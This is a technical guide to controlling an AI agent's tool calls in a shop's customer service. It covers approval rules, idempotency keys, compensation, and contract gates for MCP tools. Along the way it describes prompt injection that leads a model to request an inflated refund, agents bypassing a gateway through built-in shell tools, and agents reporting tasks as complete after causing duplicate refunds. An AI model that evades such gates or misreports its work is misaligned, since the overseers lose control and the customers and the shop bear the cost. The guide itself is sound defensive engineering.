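Showing people fewer prompts doesn't by itself make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who judged every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these excess actions, though 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, which nobody had requested. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only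 about 40 per cent of the excess actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about.

Yan compared whole designs and couldn't isolate the cause. But the "never" rules blocked 31 actions without depending on anyone's attention, and an operator can get the same benefit from a hard limit.

### A rule for each tool

The shop should therefore ask only where a limit can't keep the damage small:

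| Tool | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Run freely | It changes nothing, and the server returns only the orders of the customer who wrote in |
| `add_note` | Run and log | An employee can find and delete a bad note |
| `issue_refund` | Ask above 100 euros | Small mistakes cost less than constant interruptions |
| `delete_customer` | Always ask | Only a backup can bring the record back |

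The threshold, like the refund limit, has to apply to the total refunded on an order. Since the contract allows 20 refund calls an hour, refunds made without a person's approval can total at most 2,000 euros an hour. If that is too much, the shop can lower the threshold or the number of calls allowed.

Someone also has to be available to approve the call. The shop's agent works at night, and the customer can't approve their own refund, so calls above the threshold should wait in a queue for an employee. A call that nobody answers before a deadline should count as refused. Hosts handle approval differently when no user is present. *When Neither Side Confirms* reports that Codex CLI refused calls that nobody could approve, whereas Crush, another coding agent, approves them automatically when it runs without a user. An operator should test how the host handles such calls before leaving an agent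 unattended.

### What the screen shows and what the approval covers

For a refund of 120 euros, the employee might see this:

```text
Refund 120.00 euros to the customer's card?

Order      A-10577: floor lamp, paid 120.00, nothing refunded so far
Customer   M. Weber, who sent the e-mail
Reason     damaged
Message    none
Undo       only if the customer returns the money
Source     the agent has read text from outside the shop
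Tool       issue_refund, shop's customer server, definition 9f2c...
```

The host fills in this screen from the call's arguments and the shop's database. Raw arguments would show the amount as 12000, which a tired employee could misread. A command can be just as hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether the user can reverse an action, so the screen includes a line on undoing the refund.

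The model's account of the call shouldn't replace any of these lines, because a planted instruction can make the model describe a large payment as a small correction. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested language models as approvers and found that an approval card built from the call's actual effect largely removed the influence of the agent's justifications, even when the agent's text was still on the screen. These tests don't show whether people would benefit as much.

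The employee has approved one call, and the approval must not cover any other. The host can store it like this:

```json
{
  "server": "https://tools.example.com/mcp",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "definition_digest": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "arguments_digest": "sha256:41d7...",
  "customer_id": "C-2210",
  "approved_by": "head of payments",
  "expires": "2026-11-20T15:00:00Z",
  "uses_left": 1
}
```

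Just before sending the call, the host computes both digests again, using the same canonical form as for pins, and compares every entry. If the model has changed the amount, the order or the message to the customer, the employee has to approve the new version. The employee also has to approve again if the tool's definition has changed during a delayed approval, but the digest can't detect changes to the tool that don't appear in its definition. If the supplier publishes a release number for its server, the record should include that too. The record's last entry prevents a second refund from using the same approval.

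An "always allow" button defeats the purpose of asking, because it approves every future call to the tool, whatever the arguments. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Hosts should leave the button out for destructive tools.

A server that asks for approval through elicitation may not store the first request, so it can send the host a string called `requestState`, which the host returns with the user's answer. Model Context Protocol requires servers to treat the returned string as if an attacker had written it, and to protect it against changes if it affects authorization. The supplier could put the order number and the amount into the string, sign it with a secret key, and check that both values match the repeated call. Without that check, a faulty host could get approval for 120 euros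 and repeat the call with 420 euros.

A signature doesn't prove that a person answered, because the host could write `accept` on its own. A supplier that distrusts the host can use elicitation's URL mode to send the employee to an approval page on the supplier's own website. In that mode, `accept` means only that the employee agreed to open the page, so the server has to wait for their decision on the page.

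### Sandboxes instead of prompts

Many developers would rather have no prompts at all. According to a Model Context Protocol post from March, those who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. The evidence on prompt fatigue supports them, because a sandbox applies the same limits on the five-hundredth call as on the first. A sandboxed coding agent can work on a copy of a project, and if it deletes everything, the developer makes another copy. Asking about each command there would only train people to stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability.

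A sandbox limits what code can reach on the machine where it runs, but not what a permitted call does elsewhere. All four of the shop's tools act on the supplier's server, so an agent in a perfect sandbox could still pay the wrong customer or erase a record. It could also send private data through a connection it needs for its work, such as the reply to a customer. Code written inside a sandbox can also do harm later, when a developer copies it into a live system.

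VS Code skips its prompt for servers that run in a sandbox. That is reasonable for a server that converts files, but not for one that holds the key to a payment account. For such tools, narrow credentials limit the possible damage, as a sandbox does for a file converter. If the agent rarely has a good reason to delete a customer, the shop can give it credentials that don't allow deletion and leave deletions to employees.

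## Retrying and undoing calls that change something

The agent requests the 25-euro refund for the broken lamp, and no reply arrives before the host's time limit. The request may have been lost on the way to the server, or the handler may have paid the customer and only the reply was lost. The timeout is the same in both cases, so the host can't determine from it whether the customer was paid.

It could send the call again, assume that the call worked, or reverse the refund by charging the customer's card. Any of these can go wrong:

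| Reaction | If the refund went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send it again | The customer gets 50 euros | The customer gets 25 euros, as intended |
| Assume success | The customer has 25 euros, as intended | The customer gets nothing |
| Reverse it | The customer is back where they started | The customer loses another 25 euros |

MCP doesn't prevent a retried call from taking effect twice. Hosts used to be able to resume a broken response stream, but the 2026-07-28 revision removed this. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a broken stream now loses the request in progress, and the host must issue it again as a new request with a new ID. The handler may already have finished its work, and the server can't use the new ID to recognize a repeated refund, for example. Operators should therefore switch off automatic retries for any tool that isn't safe to repeat.

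In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured what such repeats do. Across 25,930 test runs, agents worked with six simulated services while the test software injected timeouts and other faults and recorded every effect. In runs with a fault, client software that silently repeated failed calls cut the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72 to 50 per cent.

### Eight effect anomalies

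Trofimov and Novikov, who also ran the census of annotations, list eight ways in which the effects of a task can end up inconsistent with its outcome. They call these patterns anomalies, a term from database research. The examples here are adapted to the shop:

| Anomaly | Example | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | The agent repeats a refund that had gone through | An operation identifier that the server recognises |
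| Missing | The agent closes the case, but the refund never went out | A status query |
| Orphaned | The shop charges a card to reverse a refund that never went out | A status query before any reversal |
| Leftover | The shop calls off a return, but the store credit for it remains | A declared compensation, or a hold |
| Premature | An e-mail promises a refund that the manager then refuses | A dry run, or a hold |
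| Contaminated | An e-mail names a collection time that another part of the task then cancels | Identifiers that show which effects depend on which |
| Conflicting | Two agents rewrite the same delivery address, each starting from the old one | A fixed order for changes to one record |
| Phantom | The shop withdraws an order for a spare part, but the maker has already built it | Control over who sees an effect before it is final |

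A duplicated effect occurs when two attempts at one operation both take effect. To prevent it, the server needs an identifier that stays the same for every attempt. A network can also deliver one request twice without reporting an error, so duplicates can occur even when the agent never retries. Because the agent sees no error in that case, only an identifier sent with the first attempt can prevent the duplicate.

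A missing effect occurs when the agent treats a task as complete although a required effect never happened. With a status query, the host could check whether refund 5f0c exists before closing the case. A server that silently drops a second copy of a request prevents a double payment, but the host still doesn't know whether the first copy worked. The server should instead answer the repeat with the original result, which solves both problems.

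An orphaned compensation is a reversal made without knowing whether there was anything to reverse. Trofimov and Novikov count it as an error even when there was something to reverse. A `cancel_refund` tool would be acceptable if it looked up the original refund itself and did nothing when none existed.

A leftover effect is a change that remains after the task that made it has failed. In one example, an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget, so the agent cancels the trip. The hotel refunds the money but the airline doesn't. With a declared compensation, the agent would have known beforehand whether it could cancel the flight, until when and at what cost. A hold would have reserved the seat without buying it.

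The list isn't proven complete. It also leaves out planning mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order, which no identifier or status query would catch.

### Checking before a retry

The obvious remedy is to check whether the call took effect before repeating it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a wrapper around each tool to do this. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the current state. It reports success if the effect is there, repeats the call once if the effect is absent, and waits and checks again if the check is inconclusive. The check has to cover the whole effect, because a record can exist with half its fields empty.

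In a simulation with frequent faults, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72 to 20 per cent on one task and from 76 to 20 per cent on another. This comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the researchers had instructed the unprotected agent to retry without checking. The test also used only one small model and 25 runs per setting. In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, so most of the benefit came from checking.

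Strong models already check whether a write went through before retrying it, even without a wrapper. In Li's tests, six leading models duplicated only 0.5 per cent of writes whose reply was lost after a timeout. When the server returned a general error after carrying out the write, they duplicated 8 per cent, and two weaker models duplicated 47 per cent. Because a call can take effect and still return an error, the contract should list which of a tool's errors guarantee that nothing changed.

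Checking fails when the first request is still pending. For example, an agent may check while a refund is waiting in the payment service's queue, find no refund and send another, and then both go through. In this situation, the same six models created a duplicate in 56 per cent of runs.

Li proves that no amount of checking can fix this without a limit on how long a request can remain in progress. The proof compares a request that is lost with one that takes effect after a delay δ. Let λ be the time before a new effect becomes visible to a check. An agent that always completes the task within a time T of the timeout must resend a lost request within T. If δ is greater than T + λ, every check before the agent resends the request gives the same answer in both cases. The agent therefore also resends the delayed request, and the effect happens twice.

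If the supplier guarantees that no request stays in progress longer than Δ, the host can wait for Δ + λ and then check. In a simulation where the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave 99 per cent success without duplicates. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an assumed limit of one hour gave only 84 per cent, and the average run took 50 minutes. When keys that let the server recognise a repeat were attached automatically, 94 per cent of runs succeeded, in an average of 1.5 minutes. The exact figures depend on the simulated delays.

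A tool with no way to check whether a write succeeded can even be safer than one with a misleading check. Leading models duplicated 13 per cent of the writes they could not look up, compared with about 30 per cent of the non-idempotent writes they could. They trusted the lookup when there was one, but otherwise they usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew whether the write had succeeded.

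### The idempotency key, step by step

An idempotency key identifies one intended effect, and the caller sends the same key with every attempt. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard way to send one with ordinary web requests. A later version (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is still a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. In MCP, the supplier has to add the key to the tool's input schema as an ordinary argument.

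For the lamp, the process would be:

1. Before the first attempt, the host creates a random key and saves it with the refund's arguments.
2. The host adds the key to the call as `idempotency_key`, an argument that it hides from the model.
3. The handler saves the key with a digest of the other arguments, then passes the same key to the payment service.
4. The payment service pays the refund, and the handler saves the result under the key.
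5. If the reply gets lost, the host sends the same arguments and key under a new MCP request ID.
6. The handler finds the key and returns the saved result without paying again.

A simplified handler could look like this:

```python
def issue_refund(args, key):
    digest = digest_of(args)             # without the key
    row = db.get_or_create(key, digest)  # one atomic step
    if row.digest != digest:
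        raise ToolError("This key belongs to a different refund.")
    if row.result is None:
        row.result = payments.refund(args, idempotency_key=key)
        db.save(row)
    return row.result
```

Munjal, in slides for an MCP developer summit in India, recommends saving the key and the effect in one database transaction, so that a crash can't save one without the other. This works for `add_note`, whose effect is a row in the supplier's own database. A refund happens at the payment service, so the handler could crash after the payment but before it saves the result. The retry then finds a key with no result and calls the payment service again. If the payment service recognises the key too, it won't pay the customer twice. The shop should ask its supplier whether the handler passes the key to the payment service, because without it a retry could issue a second refund.

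The host should create the key because models don't do so reliably. When every write in Li's tests accepted a key, four models usually supplied one without being told, and the share of faulty runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. Among runs with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of 56 other retries where the first attempt had carried no key, 68 per cent led to a duplicate. In two more, the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to a duplicate.

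The model can also cause a duplicate refund when the host creates the key. If the model receives the timeout and proposes the refund again, the host might treat the proposal as a new refund and create a new key. A simple rule for the shop is to allow no other refund on an order while the outcome of one is unknown. The approval record permits a single use, so it should include the key, and a retry with the same key should count as part of that use.

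Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the action, its arguments and a time period. The host doesn't have to store anything, but a retry in the next period would get a different key. Two genuine refunds of 25 euros on the same order within one period would share a key, and the customer would receive only one. A random key saved before the first attempt avoids both problems.

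If a known key arrives with different arguments, the server should reject the call, as Li's simulated billing service does, following the payment company Stripe. If the server returned the old result, the agent could treat 80 euros as paid when only 25 had been, and carrying out the new call would defeat the purpose of the key. The host therefore has to resend the saved arguments exactly instead of having the model write the call again, since the model might reword the message to the customer.

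A key stops working once the server deletes it. Agentic AI Wiki's *Idempotency, Retries & Side-Effect Safety* advises keeping keys for longer than the longest possible delay before a retry, including recovery from an outage of several hours. If the shop's agent fails on a Friday evening and an employee restarts it on Monday, a key that expired after 24 hours would not stop the refund from going out twice. The supplier can prevent this by storing the key permanently with the refund, which takes up very little space. If the supplier won't do that, the host should refuse to retry after the key has expired.

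Some tools don't need a key. Munjal suggests having calls set a value instead of changing it by an amount. Setting a customer's store credit to 35 euros twice has the same result as setting it once, unlike adding 10 euros twice. But a late retry could overwrite a newer balance, so the handler should also check that the current balance is the one the caller expected before changing it.

### Compensation and its limits

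A compensation is an action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987, builds long tasks from steps that each have a compensation. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations of the completed steps, starting with the last. An agent arranging a replacement lamp might reserve one from stock, book a courier and grant store credit for the delay. If granting the credit fails, the agent cancels the courier and then releases the lamp.

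The result isn't the same as if nothing had happened. The courier may keep a fee, and another customer may have found the lamp out of stock in the meantime. Some effects can't be compensated for. The agent can send a correction after a mistaken e-mail, but the customer has read the first one. A customer who has spent a refund may be unable or unwilling to return it.

Compensation also can't undo what people have already done in response to a call. Suppose the agent tells the customer to throw the broken lamp away, and the shop then withdraws the offer because it needs the lamp as evidence for the manufacturer. If the customer has already thrown the lamp away, withdrawing the offer doesn't bring it back. The only protection is to delay the message until the decision is final.

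A compensation is itself a call, so it can time out and needs its own key. It also needs approval if its side-effect class requires it. Charging a customer's card to recover a duplicate refund moves money, so the agent shouldn't do it without approval.

### Dry runs and holds

Preventing an unwanted effect is often easier than reversing it. A dry run reports what a call would do without doing it. For the shop, a separate read-only tool, `preview_refund`, is safer than a `dry_run` argument on `issue_refund`, because a model could leave the argument out and a faulty handler could ignore it. The preview can go out of date before the payment, so the `issue_refund` handler has to check the order again when it pays.

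A hold makes an effect provisional. For example, the supplier could have `delete_customer` hide a record for 30 days before erasing it. A mistaken deletion would be reversible during that time, and the tool would move from the shop's destructive class to its write class. A hold should state when it expires and who can see it in the meantime. Trofimov and Novikov point out that some tasks allow neither a dry run nor a hold. An agent that negotiates a price can learn the other side's reaction only by making an offer.

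### Atomix and Cordon

Researchers have also built runtimes that delay effects on behalf of the tools. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group the calls of a task into a transaction. Each tool gets an adapter, a small piece of code that assigns its effects to one of three main classes:

- Reversible effects, such as a hotel reservation, happen immediately, and Atomix runs their compensations if the task fails.
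- Bufferable effects, such as a change to a local file, wait until the task succeeds.
- Irreversible effects, such as an e-mail or a transfer, also wait, and the agent receives only a notice that the call is in a queue.

Once the agent has made all its calls, the program that coordinates the agents closes the transaction to further changes. Atomix gives operations ascending numbers and lets a transaction T take final effect only if

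frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

Here e(T) is the highest number among T's operations. The coordinating program raises frontier(r) to n only when every transaction on r with a number below n has finished. If two agents work on the same order, the later one therefore waits for the earlier one and has to start again if the data it read has changed.

In a test of 30 customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault, agents using Atomix completed 57 per cent of tasks without leftovers or duplicates. Agents using six other methods completed between 0 and 7 per cent. Replay, which saves the agent's progress and replays it after a failure, reached 53 per cent, so the test doesn't show that Atomix recovers better than replay. Atomix released none of 500 messages that should never have gone out, while replay released 40 per cent and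 sagas 80 per cent. Two other methods that held messages back also released none, but Mohammadi and colleagues report that these took more code for each tool.

The results depend on correct adapters. When the researchers deliberately misclassified irreversible messages, 60 per cent of the invalid ones were sent. Every call must also pass through an adapter, and the coordinating program must not mark earlier work as finished too soon. Atomix is a single-process prototype, and its developers don't claim that it prevents duplicates across crashes in a distributed system.

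*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the combined effect of a task's steps. Its runtime applies file changes to a shadow copy that only the agent sees, and holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox, each with an idempotency key. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole task, including which results went into which message. This can catch an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarises the log and tries to post the summary to a chat channel, even though each step looks normal on its own.

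Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its main test before any harmful effect occurred, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built these workflows around risks that spread over several steps, which Cordon is designed to detect, so the figures don't show how well it would handle other risks. Cordon undid local changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 26.

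That rollback applies only to changes Cordon can observe, mainly files, and can't recall a released e-mail. After a crash, Cordon resends a released action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the action for a person to examine.

Neither runtime removes the uncertainty of the timed-out refund. A queued call can still time out when the runtime sends it, so the tool still needs a key or a status query. A runtime also can't release several irreversible effects at exactly the same moment. If the refund goes out but the next payment, through another supplier, fails, the task is half done unless both tools support a joint commitment. Because the shop's tasks are short, it can get much of the benefit by paying the refund, confirming it, and only then writing to the customer.

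### A policy for each tool

The host should apply the retry policy itself rather than rely on the agent's report. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate. Comparing the host's call log with the payment account every night would find double refunds that nobody had noticed.

The contract already records how to undo each of the shop's four tools. The policy adds what to do after a timeout and when an employee may start undoing a call:

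| Tool and class | After an unknown outcome | When an employee may undo it |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order`, read-only | Retry up to three times, with longer pauses | Nothing to undo |
| `add_note`, write | Retry with the same key; without key support, retry once and accept a possible second note | At any time |
| `issue_refund`, destructive | Retry with the same key and arguments; without key support, stop and have an employee check the payment account | Once the payment account shows that the money went out |
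| `delete_customer`, destructive | Retry while the approval is valid | Once no retry is outstanding |

An employee who finds no refund in the payment account shouldn't pay again right away, because the original request may still be in progress. They first need the supplier to confirm that the request has failed or to cancel it.

Repeating a deletion is safe only if nobody has restored the record in the meantime. If an employee restores a mistakenly deleted customer record from a backup, a delayed retry would delete it again. The host should therefore cancel any outstanding retries before the employee starts the restoration, and the supplier should give the restored record a new identifier so that an old request can't match it.

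## Enforcing the contract on each call

A contract has an effect only if a program checks each proposed call against it. That program, the gate, then forwards the call, holds it for a person to review, or refuses it.

### The complete contract for refunds

The shop's decisions about `issue_refund` fit in one file. The example assumes the supplier has added the `customer_id` and `idempotency_key` arguments, which the host fills in.

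```yaml
contract: issue_refund
contract_version: 3
approved_by: head of payments
approved_on: 2026-09-07

tool:
  server: https://tools.example.com/mcp
  name: issue_refund
  definition_digest: "sha256:9f2c..."
  protocol: "2026-07-28"
  model: the dated snapshot that the shop tested

schemas:
  input: {file: refund_in.json, digest: "sha256:c05b..."}
  output: {file: refund_out.json, digest: "sha256:7ad1..."}
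  filled_by_host: [customer_id, idempotency_key]

effects:
  class: destructive
  can_disclose_data: true
  undo: customer must return the money
  after_timeout: retry with the same key and arguments

approval:
  ask_above: 10000        # cents, total per order
  if_no_answer: refuse

limits:
  max_refunded: 50000     # cents, total per order
  calls_per_hour: 20
  error_budget: 5 failures per 1000 calls
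```

The schemas are in separate files, so the contract stores a digest of each. Otherwise, somebody could raise the maximum amount without changing the contract. The gate sets the two host-filled fields aside before it validates the rest, because the shop's stricter schema rejects any field it doesn't list.

The agent must not be able to edit this file. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps its policy on a separate machine the agent has no credentials for. The default policy also blocks any tool it doesn't list.

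### One call through the gate

Gupta's ToolContractGate is a useful model because its checks are few and run in a fixed order. It works with tools that have an OpenAPI file, a standard description of a web interface. Here are its ten checks, applied to the 25-euro refund for the broken lamp:

| | Check | Question | The lamp refund | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity | Does a contract exist under this ID? | Yes | Block |
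| 2 | Version | Does the contract allow the requested version? | Yes, version 3 | Block |
| 3 | Tool binding | Is this the tool that the contract names? | Yes | Block |
| 4 | Scope | Does the caller have the required permissions? | Yes, it may issue refunds | Block |
| 5 | Input schema | Are the arguments valid? | Yes, 2500 cents to the card | Block |
| 6 | Provenance | Did the stored OpenAPI file match its digest at startup? | Yes | Block |
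| 7 | Side effect | Is the declared effect within the contract's class? | Yes, both are destructive | Block |
| 8 | Confirmation | Does the request admit to lacking a required confirmation? | No, 25 euros needs none | Block |
| 9 | Payload limit | Is the request small enough? | Yes | Warn |
| 10 | Audit class | Is the declared logging class strict enough? | Yes | Review |

If no contract exists, the procedure stops at the first check. Otherwise it runs all the remaining checks, even if one fails, so the result lists every violation.

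The most severe violation determines the decision. From most to least severe, the decisions are block, review, warn and allow. The host should drop a blocked call and hold a call marked for review until a person has checked it. A warning lets the call through, and a call with no violations is allowed. If a request is too large and declares too low an audit class, the decision is review. If it also names the wrong tool, the decision is block.

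The shop needs further checks for its hourly limit, the total refunded on an order, the approval record and the current digest of the tool's definition. Gupta's contract has a field for the request rate, but the prototype doesn't count requests. If two 60-euro refunds on one order arrive together, the gate could read a refunded total of zero for each and let both through, since each is below the 100-euro threshold. To prevent this, the gate should check the total and add the new amount in a single database step before it forwards the call. It should subtract the amount only once it knows that the refund failed.

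### A blocked call and its record

In Gupta's demonstration, a request cites the contract for `prom_query`, a tool that queries metrics, but names `vault.read_secret` as the tool to call. The gateway rejects it because the names differ. The log shows both names, the decision and the reason, and the error sent to the caller includes a trace ID, `b3db08ca`, for matching the error to the log entry. The demonstration uses an older part of the software, and Gupta doesn't present its log as durable audit storage.

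A fuller record for the shop could look like this. A planted instruction has made the model request a refund of 800 euros:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-06T22:14:07Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1e09ab",
  "task": "e-mail 58213",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "contract_version": 3,
  "definition_digest": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "arguments_digest": "sha256:b806...",
  "violations": [
    {"check": "input_schema", "field": "amount",
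     "expected": "at most 50000", "found": 80000, "severity": "block"},
    {"check": "approval", "expected": "approval above 10000",
     "found": "none", "severity": "review"}
  ],
  "mode": "enforce",
  "decision": "block",
  "forwarded": false
}
```

`decision` and `forwarded` are separate fields because the host can send a call even after the gate returns a decision to block it. The component that sends calls should therefore fill in `forwarded`. The gate should also record the calls it allows, so that if a refund is wrong, the shop can see which contract version allowed it.

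Kodathala's gateway makes tampering visible by linking its records in a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the one before it. An intruder who can rewrite the whole database could rebuild the chain, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. When a customer requests deletion, the gateway erases the encrypted contents of a record but leaves its row in place, so the chain can stay intact.

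The gate also needs a rule for when the log is unavailable. The design in *Bounded Agents* (2026) blocks any action it can't record. In the shop, employees would then have to pay refunds by hand until the log was working again.

### What the benchmark measured

Gupta tested the program on 45 synthetic requests, of which 35 were unsafe and ten were safe:

| Configuration | Unsafe requests detected | Of these, block or review |
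|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 |
| Schema check only | 8 | 8 |
| All checks except the schema | 27 | 24 |
| All checks except the version | 32 | 29 |
| All ten checks | 35 | 32 |

The schema check alone missed requests that were well formed but named the wrong tool, lacked a permission or declared a stronger effect than the contract allows. The full gate detected all 35, but it only issued a warning for three oversized requests, so a host would still have sent them.

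The checks blocked or held none of the ten safe requests. Even in a random sample of real calls, that result would be compatible with a false-block rate of up to 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The requests weren't a random sample, because Gupta wrote all the cases as well as the checks and used no production traffic. The paper's count of 900 evaluations comes from running the same 45 cases in 20 configurations.

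The provenance check didn't affect the results, because no case tested it. It runs only at startup, and when Gupta edited an OpenAPI file while the program was running, the program's decisions stayed the same until a restart. The check also covers a stored file rather than the live tool, so it doesn't replace comparing the definition's digest at each fetch.

The side-effect check depends on what the request declares, and the program skips it if the request declares nothing. A tool still declared read-only after its handler has begun to write records will pass. The confirmation check has a similar gap, since it rejects a request only if the request explicitly states that there was no confirmation. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also compares declared with observed behaviour, but the shop can observe little of what happens on its supplier's server.

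Finally, the host has to enforce the gate's decision. ToolContractGate answers a valid query with HTTP status 200, the code for success, even when the decision is block. A host that reads only the status code would forward every blocked call. The request also selects the gate's mode, and one mode allows everything. The experimental version doesn't verify who selected the mode, so an operator should lock it in the gate's own configuration.

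Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The full set of checks averaged 0.18 milliseconds on a developer's machine, though the timer rounded down to whole milliseconds.

Kodathala's evaluation was also run by the system's own author, and it used a public set of simulated banking tasks. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. A strict list of recipients will block any payment a customer makes to someone new.

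### Where to put the gate

The gate can be part of the host, part of the server, or a separate gateway on the network between them.

| Place | What it can see | How a call could bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The conversation, the customer's identity, the definition that the model read, and the call | Through the agent's built-in tools, or code that the agent runs |
| Network gateway | Calls and results from every host that connects through it | Through a local server, or a direct connection with separate credentials |
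| Server | The caller's credentials, the arguments, and the data that the call would change | Through another route to the same data, or if the server's owner removes the check |

The host has the most context. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) call it the final programmable control point before a tool call. They sorted attacks on MCP by the first component that could stop each one, and found that existing defences concentrate on the tools and leave gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain.

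A network gateway can apply the same contract to several hosts, including those with no approval step, but it can't inspect calls to local servers. For remote servers, *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) points out that a gateway that intercepts encrypted traffic has to decrypt it to read even the headers. Giving the host the gateway's address instead of the server's is simpler.

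A model can bypass a gateway even without an attacker. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. He recommends checking the configuration for overlapping tools, blocking all network traffic that doesn't pass through the gateway, and storing the credentials in the gateway. The last measure helps the shop most, because a direct call to the supplier would then fail without a key.

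Designers can easily overestimate how many routes a gate covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts the gate in the kernel, the core of an operating system. In the paper's first version, the author claimed that the gate covered all 123 routes from agent to system, but withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 routes, of which the gate covered 43.

A gateway is the only one of these places the shop fully controls. The host still has to tell the gateway which customer the agent is answering, and the server still has to check that the order belongs to that customer. If the shop rented the whole agent as a service, it might get logs but no way to intercept calls. Its only option would then be to review those logs afterwards, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), and a review can find a wrong refund but can't prevent it.

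Separate gates can also enforce different rules. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes three teams that each maintain their own gate, and a new threshold that reaches two of the gates but not the third. It proposes generating the settings for every gate from one source, which for the shop would be the contract file.

### An independent test of gateways

Gateway products differ in more than their rules. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, tested seven widely used MCP gateways on 450 customer-service, finance and travel tasks. Four of the gateways give the model a full list of tools, and three make it search for the tools it needs. The averages with GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, were:

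| Measure | Full list | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Successful attacks through the user's prompt | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Successful attacks through tools or the data they return | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Tokens per turn with 1,500 irrelevant tools added | 233,300 | 12,600 |

Searching made attacks through tools less successful because fewer malicious tools reached the model. It made no difference to attacks in the user's prompt, because a gateway's choice of which tools to show doesn't filter the prompt.

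All seven gateways ran with their default settings, and each test ran once. The results show that many attacks still work when a gateway is installed without added rules, but they don't show how well a contract would block harmful calls.

A low attack success rate can also mislead when the agent fails at most tasks, including the attacker's. With the older GPT-5.1, only 11.3 per cent of attacks through tools succeeded against one gateway, but the agent completed just 23.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

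### The interceptor proposal, SEP-1763

MCP has no standard place to attach a gate. Gaikwad surveyed twelve programs that sit between hosts and servers, and none could replace another without changes to the host's or server's configuration. Cloud providers also have their own mechanisms. *Types of interceptors*, from AWS, for example, describes custom code that runs before AWS's gateway calls a tool.

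SEP-1763 would standardise these attachment points, called interceptors. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* describes two types: validators, which inspect a message and pass or fail it, and mutators, which change it, for example by removing personal data. An outgoing message goes through the mutators first, so the validators check the version that will be sent. An incoming message goes through the validators first, before anything changes it. Both types have an audit mode that records what they would have done.

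The proposal isn't part of MCP yet. A working group formed on 21 April 2026, and its charter lists the proposal as a draft. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), the original proposal closed the next day in favour of a revised one, number 2624, which was still open on 1 May. MCP's index of proposals, with entries up to 5 October, lists neither number. An experimental version written in Go, *MCP Interceptors* (2026), already includes a validator that can block tool calls.

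Even if MCP adopts the proposal, operators will still have to write the rules an interceptor enforces. The shop can keep its contract in a separate file, rather than in one product's settings, so that it can later move the rules to a standard interceptor.

### Shadow mode

A new contract will probably block some legitimate calls. In shadow mode, the gate runs every check and records its decision but forwards the call regardless. The shop could introduce its contract in five steps:

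1. Run the gate on past calls from the log, after an employee has marked which of them were legitimate.
2. Switch on shadow mode for live calls.
3. Review every call that the gate would have stopped, and decide whether the call or the contract was wrong.
4. Correct the contract, give it a new version number and test it on the same calls again.
5. Start enforcing the clear cases, and send the doubtful ones to an employee.

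*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends a similar order. The operator starts in shadow mode, where disagreements reveal missing categories and ambiguous rules, and then enforces narrow permissions and clear refusals while people continue to review consequential actions. It also advises keeping the same record format and policy hashes throughout, so the evidence behind a later change remains usable.

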